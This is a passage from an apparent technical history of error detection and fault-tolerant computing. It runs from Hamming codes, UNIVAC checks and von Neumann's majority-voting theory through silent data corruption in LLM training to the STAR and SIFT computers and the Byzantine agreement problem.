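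The seven-digit code has a minimum distance of 3, and Hamming proved that no code of that length can correct single errors with more valid strings. Seven binary digits have 128 combinations, of which 16 are valid. Each valid string and its seven neighbours at distance 1 form a group of eight, and the 16 groups account for all 128 combinations. As a result, a string with two errors is always at distance 1 from the wrong valid string.

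Suppose the digits in positions 5 and 6 of the string for 12 both change, turning 0111100 into 0111010. Checks 1 and 2 fail and check 4 passes, so the circuit wrongly locates the error at position 3. Changing that digit adds a third error and gives 0101010, the valid string for 2. Every check now passes, and the machine continues with 2 in place of 12, whereas a machine that only detected errors would have stopped.

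Hamming added an eighth digit, a parity check on the whole string, which raises the minimum distance to 4. A single error makes the number of 1s odd, and the other checks give its position as before. Two errors leave the number even but make some of the other checks fail, so the circuit can stop instead of making a false correction. Three errors make the number odd again, so the circuit treats them as a single error and makes a false correction.

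A designer can also use the seven-digit code only for detection, stopping the machine whenever a check fails. The code then detects any one or two errors, because it takes at least three changes to turn one valid string into another. The choice between detection and correction depends on how harmful a stop is compared with a wrong result. Babbage had preferred to stop, but Hamming preferred correction because he wanted his results on Monday. With errors as rare as one in millions of operations, two in the same short string should be much rarer, provided that errors occur independently. A single fault that disturbs several neighbouring digits makes double errors as common as the fault itself.

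Correction also needed extra equipment, and the seven-digit code used 1.75 times as many digits as the data alone. Hamming wrote that very little was known about the economics of such codes, and he expected people to use them first in extreme conditions, such as long unattended operation, very large systems that one failure could disable, and signalling through noise or deliberate jamming. At the end of 1951 Andrews expected a computer with the code to outperform anything then known in unattended running, but as far as he knew nobody had built one.

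### Arithmetic and duplicated circuits

A code of this kind protects digits in storage or in transit, but not the arithmetic done on them. An adder produces new digits, which need new check digits. If a faulty adder computes 2 + 2 as 5, the next circuit calculates the check digits for 5 and stores 0100101, a valid string that will pass every later check. Babbage's logarithm cards had a similar weakness.

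*Number, Please*, written in the early 1980s, claims that thanks to parity checking, commercial computers "cannot, strictly speaking, err" and cannot deliver 2 + 2 = 5 unless somebody has programmed them to. Parity checking alone does not guarantee this, even if one ignores double errors.

The most direct way to check an adder is to build another and compare the results. The Eckert–Mauchly Computer Corporation, founded by two of the ENIAC's designers, did this with an entire computer. Its BINAC, built for the Northrop Aircraft Company in 1949, had two processors, each with its own 512-word memory, and they continuously compared results. The duplication was expensive, and the BINAC never worked fully after delivery.

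For its next computer, the UNIVAC I, the company combined the two methods. The first UNIVAC passed its acceptance tests in March 1951 and entered service with the United States Census Bureau. In *The UNIVAC system*, Eckert, Weiner and colleagues (1951) describe how they divided the checking. The memory had no duplicate. It stored each character as six binary digits and a parity digit that made the number of 1s odd, so a character wiped to all 0s would fail the check. Every five seconds the computer interrupted its work and passed the entire memory, 12,000 characters, through a parity checker, which took 52 milliseconds, or about 1 per cent of the computing time. Any discrepancy stopped the machine.

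The engineers duplicated the essential arithmetic circuits, including the adder and the registers that held the numbers it worked on. Both sets calculated at the same time, and a circuit compared the results. If they differed, the machine stopped. Unlike a parity check, this comparison can detect any number of wrong digits, provided only one of the two sets is at fault. A simpler check on the input tapes counted the characters in each block and stopped the computer if there were not exactly 720. An operator could then read the block again and carry on if the count was right.

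After eight months of operation, Eckert and colleagues said that their faith in the results of an unchecked computer of similar size was "exceedingly low". Many faults that would have led to undetected errors had stopped the machine at once, which helped the engineers find the causes. James Weiner, one of the designers, told the 1951 conference that with these checking circuits "we do not need any program checks", meaning the tests that programmers wrote into their own calculations to catch the machine's errors.

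This confidence was reasonable for a worn tube or a bad joint, which would normally affect only one of the two sets, but less so for a design mistake, since both sets were built to the same drawings. One early UNIVAC fault came from the design. A tape that should have stopped at the end of a block ran off the reel. After much work, the engineers found that a multiplication and a backward reading of the tape had overloaded a signal that both operations used. Every UNIVAC built to that design would have had the same fault. Two adders would also agree on a wrong sum if a programmer had given them the wrong numbers, just as Lardner's human computers had agreed on their wrong figures.

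### The telephone customer

Hamming began his paper by comparing the computer with a telephone exchange. An exchange also performed a very large number of operations, and its self-checking circuits missed some failures. Customers noticed when they reached a wrong number, and complained if it kept happening. A passing fault caused only a few wrong numbers, because an exchange had many largely independent paths and the others continued to work. In a computer, the whole calculation went through the same equipment again and again, so a failure that the circuits detected stopped the machine, and one that they missed spoiled all the operations that followed.

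The telephone customer was also a good detector for a reason Hamming did not discuss. Callers know whom they want to reach, so they can tell when a call is misrouted. A scientist generally runs a long calculation because the answer is unknown. The scientist may notice an absurd result, but cannot tell a plausible wrong number from a right one by looking at it. For most errors, then, the checking circuit was the last detector in a relay computer.

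Its users seem to have accepted this. Andrews wrote in the AIEE proceedings that scientists used the results "with complete assurance". They had reported only two machine faults that led to wrong results, both at Langley Field. Andrews had received no details, and he preferred to leave them on the record because people might find the claims for self-checking more credible with two errors than with none. The record was impressive, but it came from the laboratory that had built the machines and could include only the wrong results that somebody noticed.

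## Von Neumann's reliable machine made of unreliable parts

The Bell Labs relay computers stopped when a check failed, so an engineer could find the faulty part. John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who helped design early electronic computers, thought engineers had to be this cautious because they understood so little about errors. He compared their machines with living things in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena on 20 September 1948.

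A computer's parts must be unusually reliable. A radar or television set performs millions or billions of operations to produce a result, but each one contributes so little that a few mistakes hardly matter. A computer might need a billion steps for one problem, and von Neumann estimated that in nearly 30 per cent of those steps a single error could ruin the answer.

Von Neumann argued that nerve cells malfunction too, yet the organism carries on and deals with the faulty cells at leisure. Its structure keeps errors inconspicuous and harmless. Engineers made errors as conspicuous as possible, for two reasons. A malfunctioning machine rarely recovered and would probably get worse. Also, the usual way to find a fault was to divide the machine into parts, see which part was wrong and divide that part again, which works well only if there is a single fault, so engineers had to stop the machine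 before a second one appeared. Von Neumann called this behaviour "overcaution, generated by ignorance". He overstated how well organisms cope when he claimed that the nervous system corrects all its own malfunctions in a normal lifetime, and epilepsy is an obvious counterexample. But people do go on thinking while some of their nerve cells fail, and no computer of 1948 could do anything similar.

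One of von Neumann's examples was a nerve that reports pressure by sending more pulses per second as the pressure rises. Counting pulses is a wasteful way to express a number, since a number near a million takes about a million pulses but only about 20 binary digits. But losing one pulse changes the number by only one, while an error in the first of the 20 digits changes it by more than half a million.

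### Error as part of the theory

In January 1952 von Neumann gave five lectures at the California Institute of Technology on how to build such tolerance into a machine. They were published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He treated error as "an essential part of the process under consideration" rather than an outside accident. In the lectures, an error is a malfunction that occurs with a certain probability while a machine is working. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025), a history of the idea of error in machine learning, contrasts this with the older statistical meaning, the distance between a measurement and an unknown true value. It traces the field's modern notion of error to these lectures and to Frank Rosenblatt, who took up the statistical approach for machines that learn.

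Von Neumann assumed that every part has the same probability *e* of giving the wrong output each time it operates, and asked whether a designer could still make the final result as reliable as desired. Without protection, errors accumulate until the output is useless. Suppose a circuit stores a single yes-or-no digit by passing it round a loop, and each pass has a 1 per cent chance of reversing it. By his formula, the probability that the digit is right falls towards one half, and each pass multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − 2*e*. The probability is about 57 per cent after 100 passes, and after 300 the digit is hardly more reliable than a coin toss.

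### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a machine on the same data and accept the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that a given pair is wrong and the third copy is right is *p*²(1 − *p*), and there are three such pairs. All three copies are wrong with probability *p*³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which simplifies to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 0.1, the majority is wrong with probability 0.028.

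The voter is also an unreliable part, and when it fails it outputs the opposite of the majority. The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. (If both go wrong, the errors cancel.) Adding the two cases gives

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

With *e* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.1, the output is wrong with probability of about 0.037. Three such outputs, each from a separate voter with its own three copies, can then go into another vote, and so on. The table shows the probability of a wrong output over several rounds, first with this voter and then with one that fails a fifth of the time.

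| Round of voting | Error probability if *e* = 0.01 | Error probability if *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.0106 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.0103 | 0.337 |

With the better voter, the error probability settles at about 0.0103. It can never fall below *e*, because even with correct inputs, the last voter gives a wrong answer with probability *e*.

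With the worse voter, each round raises the error probability towards one half. To find the value of *e* at which voting stops helping, we can write *p* as ½ − *d*, where *d* is the margin by which a signal is more reliable than a coin toss. Substituting this into the formula gives a new margin of (1 − 2*e*)(3/2 − 2*d*²)*d*. The vote multiplies a small margin by nearly 3/2, while the voter's failures multiply it by 1 − 2*e*. The margin can grow only if 3/2 × (1 − 2*e*) is more than 1, so *e* must be less than 1/6. If *e* is 1/6 or more, repeated voting among three cannot preserve a signal.

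A working machine needs more reliable parts than voting alone requires. Voting helps when three inputs ought to agree, but the inputs to a step in a calculation usually carry different messages, so there are no correct copies to outvote a wrong one. An error in any of three inputs may spoil the output. If each input is wrong with probability *p* and the part itself fails with probability *e*, the chance of a wrong output can rise to about *e* + 3*p*. Von Neumann alternated such steps with votes and proved that errors stay under control if *e* is below 0.0073, although more rounds of voting at each step would relax this limit. The number of parts roughly triples with every step in the longest chain of operations. A chain of 160 steps, which he did not consider excessive, would make the machine about 2 × 10<sup>76</sup> times larger, a factor he noted was somewhat more than the supposed number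 of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of lines

A machine that delivers its answer through one last part can't be more reliable than that part. Von Neumann avoided this limit with a method he called multiplexing, in which a bundle of lines, rather than a single line, carries each signal, including the answer. The proportion of active lines gives the message. If at least 93 per cent are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7 per cent are on, it means no. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

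Each basic operation then has two stages. In the first, many identical parts perform the operation side by side, each taking one line from every input bundle. This tends to increase the share of wrong lines. If two input bundles each have 4 per cent of their lines wrong, the output bundle may have about 8 per cent.

The second stage brings the share of wrong lines back down. With majority voters, the machine splits each line into three, shuffles the copies and sends them in threes to the voters, whose outputs form a new bundle of the original size. If 10 per cent of the original lines were wrong, about 2.8 per cent of the new ones will be, apart from any errors the voters add. Without the shuffling, each voter would receive three copies of the same line, all right or all wrong together, and could correct nothing.

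For his full calculation, von Neumann replaced the majority voter with a simpler part, whose output is off only when both its inputs are on. No bundle size can make a machine of these parts reliable if *e*, the chance that a part fails in one operation, is 0.0107 or more. He took *e* = 0.005, or one failure in 200 operations on average, and calculated how often an operation on whole bundles would malfunction. The last column gives the values that Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, recalculated from one of von Neumann's formulas.

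| Lines in a bundle | Malfunction probability, original | Malfunction probability, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10<sup>−2</sup> | 2.98 × 10<sup>−2</sup> |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 3.08 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 3.68 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 6.10 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 2.90 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
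| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 9.20 × 10<sup>−19</sup> |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>−23</sup> | 5.52 × 10<sup>−23</sup> |

The differences between the columns hardly affect the conclusion. A bundle of 1,000 lines is nearly useless, but a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions only a few times in ten billion operations.

Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds, and asked for an average of eight hours between errors. The tubes operate about 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> times in eight hours, so allowing an average of one error in that time requires bundles of 14,000 lines. Multiplying the number of tubes by 14,000 gives 35 million. The ENIAC, one of the two largest machines he knew of in 1948, had about 20,000 switching parts. Making the bundles 25 per cent larger would reduce errors by a further factor of 1,600. He concluded that multiplexing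 was impractical with the technology of the day, though not necessarily too bulky for parts as small as nerve cells.

Multiplexing is also unusual in that no part of the machine has to be perfect, including the parts that correct errors. The parts that restore a bundle fail as often as the parts that calculate, and the proof allows for this. But somebody still has to read the final bundle. Like other kinds of masking, the method can hide a loss of protection, since a bundle with 6 per cent of its lines wrong gives the same message as a perfect one.

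### When parts fail together

The formula for three copies is valid only if errors are independent, because it uses *p*² and *p*³ as the probabilities of two or three errors at once. If each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a perfect voter reduces the error rate to about 0.03 per cent. But if a tenth of each copy's errors come from power surges that upset all three copies in the same way, the voter passes on a wrong answer about 0.12 per cent of the time, or four times as often. Adding more copies removes most of the other errors but none of those caused by surges, so the error rate cannot fall below 0.1 per cent, even with 10,000 copies.

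Von Neumann acknowledged near the end of the lectures that his assumption was unrealistic. A part's chance of failing might depend on its inputs, history, surroundings or age, and would probably differ from part to part. He did not attempt the much harder calculation this would require. He also warned that in a circuit with feedback, a wrong signal could return to the part that produced it and make the error permanent, which was another reason for shuffling the lines.

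Warren McCulloch, the neurophysiologist who helped devise the simplified model of nerve cells that von Neumann used, recalled that von Neumann also worried about errors with a shared cause. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, McCulloch recalls him asking how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds at which his nerve cells fire, and still think, speak and walk. Whiskey affects all the cells at once, so a majority vote among them offers no obvious protection. According to McCulloch's *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required nerve cells more reliable than he could expect in a real brain.

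Later theorists relaxed some of his assumptions. Pippenger and McCann (2007), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates*, call his main result the most fundamental one in the lectures and restate it in modern terms. For any error rate a designer will accept, there is a failure rate for the parts that makes it achievable, and this failure rate does not depend on the size of the original circuit. They also describe a harsher model of failure. Faults still occur at random, independently in each part, but an imaginary adversary who knows everything about the circuit decides which faulty parts give wrong outputs. A design that survives the adversary has some protection against failures that are not quite independent, but none against a power surge that creates faults everywhere at once, because the model still assumes that faults occur independently.

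Gács (1986) points out that any information stored during a computation decays unless it is actively maintained, so reliable computing with unreliable parts requires many of them to work in parallel. Pippenger and McCann describe a simple scheme of this kind, called Toom's rule. Cells on a square grid each hold a 0 or a 1, and at every tick each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. If all the cells start with the same value and faults are rare enough, the grid preserves that value indefinitely, even against the adversary.

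This holds for temporary faults, but McCann proved that Toom's rule fails if some cells are permanently defective, however rare they are. The same is true of every other rule for two-valued cells on that grid in which changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the result from 1 to 0. A simple three-dimensional version of Toom's rule does tolerate permanent defects. But Gács argued that a large three-dimensional array is physically unrealistic, because the power it uses and the heat it gives off grow with its volume but have to pass through its surface.

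The limit of 1/6 is also specific to votes among three. Pippenger and McCann proved that machines can preserve a digit at any fault rate below one half if each cell polls enough neighbours in a suitable branching network. The number of neighbours needed rises steeply as the fault rate nears one half, at least in proportion to the inverse square of the difference between the two rates.

### Processors that miscalculate without an alarm

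Modern chips are far more reliable than vacuum tubes, and designers protect most of the chips' memory with codes like Hamming's, but these codes still do not cover the calculations. In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta reported that some processors in their data centres calculated wrongly without giving any sign of it, which the industry calls silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both reports and attributes such errors to defects in individual chips that show up only at certain temperatures or levels of use. These defects persist for long periods, unlike the passing failures that von Neumann assumed.

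Training a large language model gives rare defects many chances to do harm. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during a 54-day period of training its Llama 3 model to silent data corruption, according to a 2024 report cited by Ma and colleagues. The training used about 16,000 processors, so this amounts to one interruption per 400 years or so of processor time. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Both figures exclude any corruption that went unnoticed.

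The model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In each training step, a forward pass runs some text through the model, and the loss measures how far its predictions were from the actual text. A backward pass then calculates the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Each step starts with the weights produced by the previous one, so an error in one step can affect all the later steps.

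Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy machines always gave results identical to the last digit, so any difference had to be an error. The UNIVAC's designers had protected its adder with the same comparison of duplicates, but Ma and colleagues already knew which machine was faulty.

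Error rates varied widely among the faulty machines. On the worst, nearly 3 per cent of the values from one type of calculation were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. Errors tended to come in bursts. Some values were more than a hundred times too large, but the total error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1 per cent of its size.

When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine looked the same as on its healthy partner, but the two models' weights drifted steadily apart. This was not necessarily harmful, because many different sets of weights work about equally well. The researchers also trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks. Most of the models from faulty machines were about as accurate as the healthy machine's model, and their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training examples had been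 reordered. But one faulty machine produced a model that got every question wrong on a reading test, where the healthy machine's model scored about 91 per cent. The faulty machine's loss had looked normal until it jumped near the end of training.

### Finding a bad step

Voting would catch many of these errors, but it would triple the number of expensive processors. Large training runs already use many copies of a model, but each copy works on different text, so their gradients differ even when nothing is wrong. The system combines these gradients instead of choosing the majority, so a single extreme value can do a lot of damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes how clipping, a common safeguard, can make things worse. Clipping scales down an unusually large gradient to a fixed maximum size. If a faulty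 processor makes the size infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero, and the system throws away that step's work from every processor.

One alternative to voting is to add check sums to the calculation, much as Hamming added parity digits to a number. *CodeNet* (Dutta, Bai and colleagues, 2019) presented codes for training neural networks as a solution to von Neumann's problem. The researchers trained a small network to read handwritten digits and gave each processor a 0.0003 probability of producing garbage in any of the main operations. Without correction, the network's accuracy was very poor. With the codes, it reached 89 per cent in 2,322 seconds. Duplicating the processors and going back to a saved state after each disagreement gave the same accuracy but took 14,140 seconds. One version of the scheme also tolerates errors in its own encoding and error detection, although it still relies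 on two small verification steps that never fail.

Real defects proved harder to catch than simulated ones. Ma and colleagues tried a check-sum method on their faulty machines and found it unreliable. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the faults lay outside the circuits that multiply matrices, while the sums covered only matrix multiplication. Ma and colleagues concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best way to detect errors. They proposed an extra copy of the model that would repeat the work of a different regular copy at each step and compare gradients. Google used spare machines in a similar way to look for errors while it trained Gemini.

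Altenbernd and colleagues tested a method that needs less computation because it repeats a training step only if the step looks suspicious. The method measures the size of the changes to the weights at each step, and repeats the step if that size jumps by much more than it did early in training. They trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single processor and flipped chosen binary digits during multiplication. Errors in the backward pass did far more harm than errors in the forward pass, and only flipping the digits that set a number's order of magnitude had a measurable effect.

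In the largest model, faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.26. The detector slowed training by about 1 per cent. The researchers injected faults about once every hundred steps, much more often than they occur in practice, to get results in a reasonable time. Each uncorrected fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

Errors in the forward pass may matter more than these results suggest. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that lasting damage could come from faults in the part of the forward pass that calculates how strongly each word affects the way the model processes the others. They protected training by repeating those calculations and monitoring others, which slowed it by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent.

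The method of Altenbernd and colleagues compares a processor's output with its recent behaviour, so it can miss a defect that was present from the start or one that shifts the weights too gradually to cause a jump. Repeating a step also helps only if the second attempt is correct. It always was in the experiments, because the researchers switched the faults off before the repeat. They expect a real processor to give a different result the second time, since the work will probably be distributed differently among its circuits. If a defect spoils both attempts in the same way, the results will agree and the error will remain in the weights.

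## Computers that keep working when parts fail: SAPO, STAR and SIFT

Von Neumann's machine of bundled lines existed only on paper. In the same decade, engineers in Prague built SAPO, a computer that used majority voting to correct its errors, because they could not get parts reliable enough to do without it. Two later American projects, STAR for spacecraft and SIFT for aircraft, added ways to replace a failed part while the computer kept running.

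### SAPO and its bad relays

Antonín Svoboda designed aiming computers for anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, first in France and then in the United States. He toured American computer projects in 1947 and read von Neumann's notes at Princeton. He wanted to build a similar computer in Prague, but he told Mapstone (*An Interview with Antonin Svoboda*, 1979) that the authorities had sent all his electronics staff away for military training. Electron tubes were also unavailable, according to the Czech history site historiepocitacu.cz. Svoboda therefore used relays from Aritma, a maker of punched-card machines.

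His group soon found that these relays were badly made. The new computer, SAPO, needed perhaps 15,000 of them, and Svoboda did not expect them all to ever work at the same time. So he gave SAPO three arithmetic units, which carried out each operation simultaneously and voted on the result.

Svoboda also distrusted the heads that wrote numbers on the machine's magnetic drum, which were the first made in Czechoslovakia, and he allowed for a faulty voting circuit. One voting circuit supplied the number to be written, and the machine immediately read it back from the drum and compared it, digit by digit, with the result of a second voting circuit. A parity digit guarded against later changes. If two arithmetic units went wrong at once and the vote failed, SAPO went back one instruction and tried again. This worked well when dust made relays fail temporarily, but not when two had stuck permanently.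 If two units gave the same wrong answer, that answer would have won the vote.

Svoboda called SAPO the first fault-tolerant computer in the world. The claim is reasonable if fault tolerance means continuing to produce correct results despite a fault, since the Bell Labs machines and the UNIVAC stopped when a check failed.

His next computer, EPOS, was electronic and also fault-tolerant. By his account, an official commission wanted to show that it was a bad machine and asked the crew to switch off the fault tolerance. The crew falsely replied that there was no such switch. The commission ran the same programs for ten days and kept getting the same answers. Its request was fair, because masking hides how often parts fail. But EPOS did record its errors. A green light came on at each one, and an operator could query the computer afterwards to find where it had occurred.

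### Spares for a ten-year flight

Voting hides a failed part but does not replace it. In the 1960s the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built NASA's planetary spacecraft, was planning flights to the outer planets that would last ten years or more. Nobody could repair a computer out there, and a report of trouble near Neptune would take four hours to reach Earth, according to Time's *A Star Is Born*. Algirdas Avižienis, who later co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy, led the work on a computer that could repair itself. He introduced the term "fault tolerance" in a 1967 conference paper, according to the IT History Society.

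In *The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer*, Avižienis, Gilley and colleagues (1971) explain why they preferred spares to voting. With three voting copies of a part, only one can fail before the part stops working reliably, whereas a part with spares lasts until the final spare fails. Early calculations with idealized models suggested that spares could extend a computer's average life by a factor of ten or more, while typical voting designs would less than double it. The spares also stayed switched off, so they used no power and would probably fail less often than working units. But these gains depended heavily on the computer being able to find each fault and replace the right unit.

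### How STAR found a fault

STAR had separate units for control, arithmetic, logic, memory, and input and output, which exchanged 32-bit words over shared wires called buses. Each word travelled as eight groups of four bits, and each group had a value from 0 to 15. In a word that held a number, seven groups gave the number and the eighth was a check digit, chosen to make all eight add up to a multiple of 15.

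The number 100, for example, is 6 × 16 + 4, so its groups are 6 and 4, with zeros in front. They add up to 10, so the check digit is 5, which brings the total to 15. If a fault turns the 4 into a 5 in transit, the total becomes 16 and a circuit on the bus detects the error. A change in any single binary digit alters the total by 1, 2, 4 or 8, so the circuit always detects it. It doesn't detect a swap of two groups or a change from 0 to 15.

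This is the bookkeeper's check of casting out nines, adapted to base 16. Unlike Hamming's check digits, it works for arithmetic. The sum of the groups has the same remainder on division by 15 as the number itself, and the remainders of two numbers can be added to find the remainder of their sum. For example, 100 has remainder 10 and 50 has remainder 5. These remainders add to 15, so the sum of the two numbers, 150, must have remainder 0. A faulty adder is likely to produce a result that does not match its check digit. Logical operations treat each binary digit separately and do not preserve the code, so STAR ran two logic units and compared their outputs.

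A unit could also send a valid word at the wrong moment, or fail to send one. The units therefore reported regularly whether they had put anything on the bus, whether they had finished an operation, and whether their internal tests had found a fault. The test-and-repair processor, or TARP, determined from the current instruction which reports should arrive and compared them with the ones that did.

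### Rollback and replacement

A wrong sum from the arithmetic unit would start the following sequence:

1. The TARP detects the invalid word, identifies the likely source and stops normal work.
2. It resets all the powered units and sends the program back to its latest rollback point. At each such point, the program has already saved the numbers it needs for a restart in two separate memory units.
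3. The program repeats the work since that point. If everything now goes well, the fault was a passing one and the computer carries on.
4. If the same unit fails again, the TARP switches off its power, switches on a spare and sends the program back once more.

A STAR unit without power put only zeros on the bus, so it could not disturb the others. The all-zero word was also invalid in STAR's code, so the unit's output could not be mistaken for a number.

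Programmers still had to choose the rollback points, and the operating software had to keep the computer from repeating an action that should happen only once, such as firing an engine. A new memory unit started out empty, so software had to reload it.

The scheme depended on the TARP, so STAR ran three copies of it, kept two more as spares, and acted only on commands from at least two of the running copies. If one copy disagreed, the other two tried to correct it, and if that failed they replaced it with a spare. The designers kept the TARP as simple as they could. The vote took place in the magnetic switches that controlled each unit's power, and nothing monitored those switches. Extra components protected the switches and the buses against short circuits, but in 1971 the researchers still listed making them immune to faults as work to be done.

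STAR began running in 1969 as a laboratory model that let engineers inject temporary and permanent faults and refine the recovery methods. The long-term reliability figures in the 1971 paper are predictions based on the failure rates of components in an earlier Mars probe. JPL designed a smaller version for TOPS, a proposed spacecraft to the outer planets, but TOPS never flew, so STAR didn't either. The smaller version could weigh at most 40 pounds and use at most 40 watts, and it had to have at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years.

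### SIFT and the unstable aircraft

A spacecraft computer can usually stop briefly and go back to an earlier point in its work, but an aircraft's flight controls cannot wait long. In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by giving up much of their natural stability. They would be safe only if computers adjusted the controls continuously, and the crew would not be able to take over if the computers failed.

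*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a computer that SRI International, a research institute in California, designed with NASA funding. The name stands for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. The usual requirement for such a computer was a failure probability below one in a billion per hour over a ten-hour flight. No test could confirm this, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

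The engineers estimated that each main processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours, or a one-in-a-thousand chance during a ten-hour flight. With three processors and a simple vote, two would fail in about three flights per million. The requirement allowed only one failure of the whole system in 100 million flights. SIFT therefore had to vote and also remove failed processors from service, so that the working processors could still outvote a second one if it failed.

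SIFT used ordinary minicomputers, each with its own memory. A processor could read every other processor's memory over several buses but could write only to its own, so the others might read bad data from a faulty processor but it could not overwrite theirs. The flight programs ran in short repeated cycles. Several processors carried out each important task, and any processor that needed the result fetched all the copies and took the majority value. The processors had to agree only on which cycle they were in, and could be up to 50 millionths of a second apart. This loose timing made a brief electrical disturbance less likely to affect all the copies at the same point in a calculation.

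The software kept a record of every disagreement. A program called the global executive collected these records, decided which unit was faulty and moved its tasks elsewhere. Several processors ran the global executive and voted on its decisions, as they did for any other critical task, so SIFT had no dedicated monitor like the TARP. The executive judged a processor faulty only if at least two others had reported it. A processor that sent wrong results to just one neighbour could therefore stay in use, because the records did not show whether it or the neighbour was at fault, but the vote would still correct its errors.

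### Three clocks that cannot agree

Even loosely linked processors have to reset their clocks from time to time. The traditional method needed three clocks. Each processor read all three and set its own to the middle value, on the assumption that a single bad clock would either give the highest or lowest reading and be ignored, or fall harmlessly between the two good ones.

Suppose that two good clocks, A and B, have drifted slightly apart and show 10 and 11. A third clock, C, is faulty and sends 9 to A but 12 to B. A receives 9 and 12 is sent only to B, so each good clock finds its own value in the middle and keeps it. A and B therefore go on drifting apart until the system fails. A badly weakened pulse from C can cause the conflicting readings, because two slightly different detectors may register it at different times. Earl Migneault of NASA was the first to warn the SIFT team about obvious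 solutions like this one.

The team looked for a better method for three clocks and then proved that none could exist. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) stated the problem in general terms in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Each computer holds a private value, such as a clock or sensor reading, and exchanges messages with the others one-to-one. The working computers must all end up with the same list of values, which must be correct for every working computer but can contain any value for a faulty one.

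This is impossible with three computers, as the following situations show. In each, C sends its value to A and B, which then report to each other what they received.

| Faulty computer | C sends to A | C sends to B | B reports to A | A reports to B | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | "C sent 2" | "C sent 1" | A must record 1 |
| A | 2 | 2 | "C sent 2" | "C sent 1" | B must record 2 |
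| C | 1 | 2 | "C sent 2" | "C sent 1" | A and B must record the same value |

When B is faulty, A receives a 1 from C and a report of a 2 from B, and it has to record 1. A receives the same messages when C is faulty, so it has to record 1 then too. B's messages are likewise the same whether A or C is faulty, and B has to record 2 in both cases. So when C is faulty, A and B record different values, even though both are working and are supposed to agree. Further rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty computer can always keep the situations indistinguishable.

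Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, according to a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues. This is true for ordinary calculations, because two working processors that start from the same data get the same answer, and the third cannot outvote them whatever it sends. It can fail when a value comes from a single source, with no second copy to check it against. If a bad sensor gives the two working processors different readings, they start from different data and can get different answers even though neither is faulty.

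### Four computers for one fault

Adding a fourth computer solves the problem. Each computer sends its value to the other three, and in a second round they all pass on what they received. Every computer then has three reports of each of the others' values, and it records the majority value, or a blank if there is no majority.

If C is faulty and sends 1 to A, 2 to B and 1 to D, then A, B and D each end up with two reports of 1 and one of 2, so all three record 1. If C sends them 1, 2 and 3, they each have one report of each value, and all three leave a blank. If C is working and D is faulty, A and B each have two correct reports of C's value and at most one wrong report from D, so both record the correct value.

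In general, a system needs at least 3*m* + 1 computers to tolerate *m* faulty ones, and the method of Pease and colleagues uses *m* + 1 rounds of messages. Tolerating two faulty computers therefore takes at least seven computers, and three rounds with this method. The proof that 3*m* computers are too few divides them into three groups of at most *m*, which take the places of A, B and C in the argument above.

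In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold the result as a story about generals who surround a city and have to agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors. The loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine if it makes a component send conflicting information to different parts of a system.

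The limit disappears if the other computers can detect any change a computer makes to a message it passes on. Pease and colleagues suggested attaching a code to each message that only the sender could produce. With three computers, A could then show B the signed 1 it received from C, B could show A the signed 2, and both could detect that C had sent different values. With such codes, the working computers can agree however many others are faulty. They still need a majority to vote on the results of a calculation.

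SIFT used the four-computer method for its clocks. The processors first agreed on a list of readings, then each discarded any that were too far from the rest and took the middle value of what remained. If a faulty sensor sends the same wrong reading to every computer, the working computers will still agree on it.

### What the SIFT team had proved

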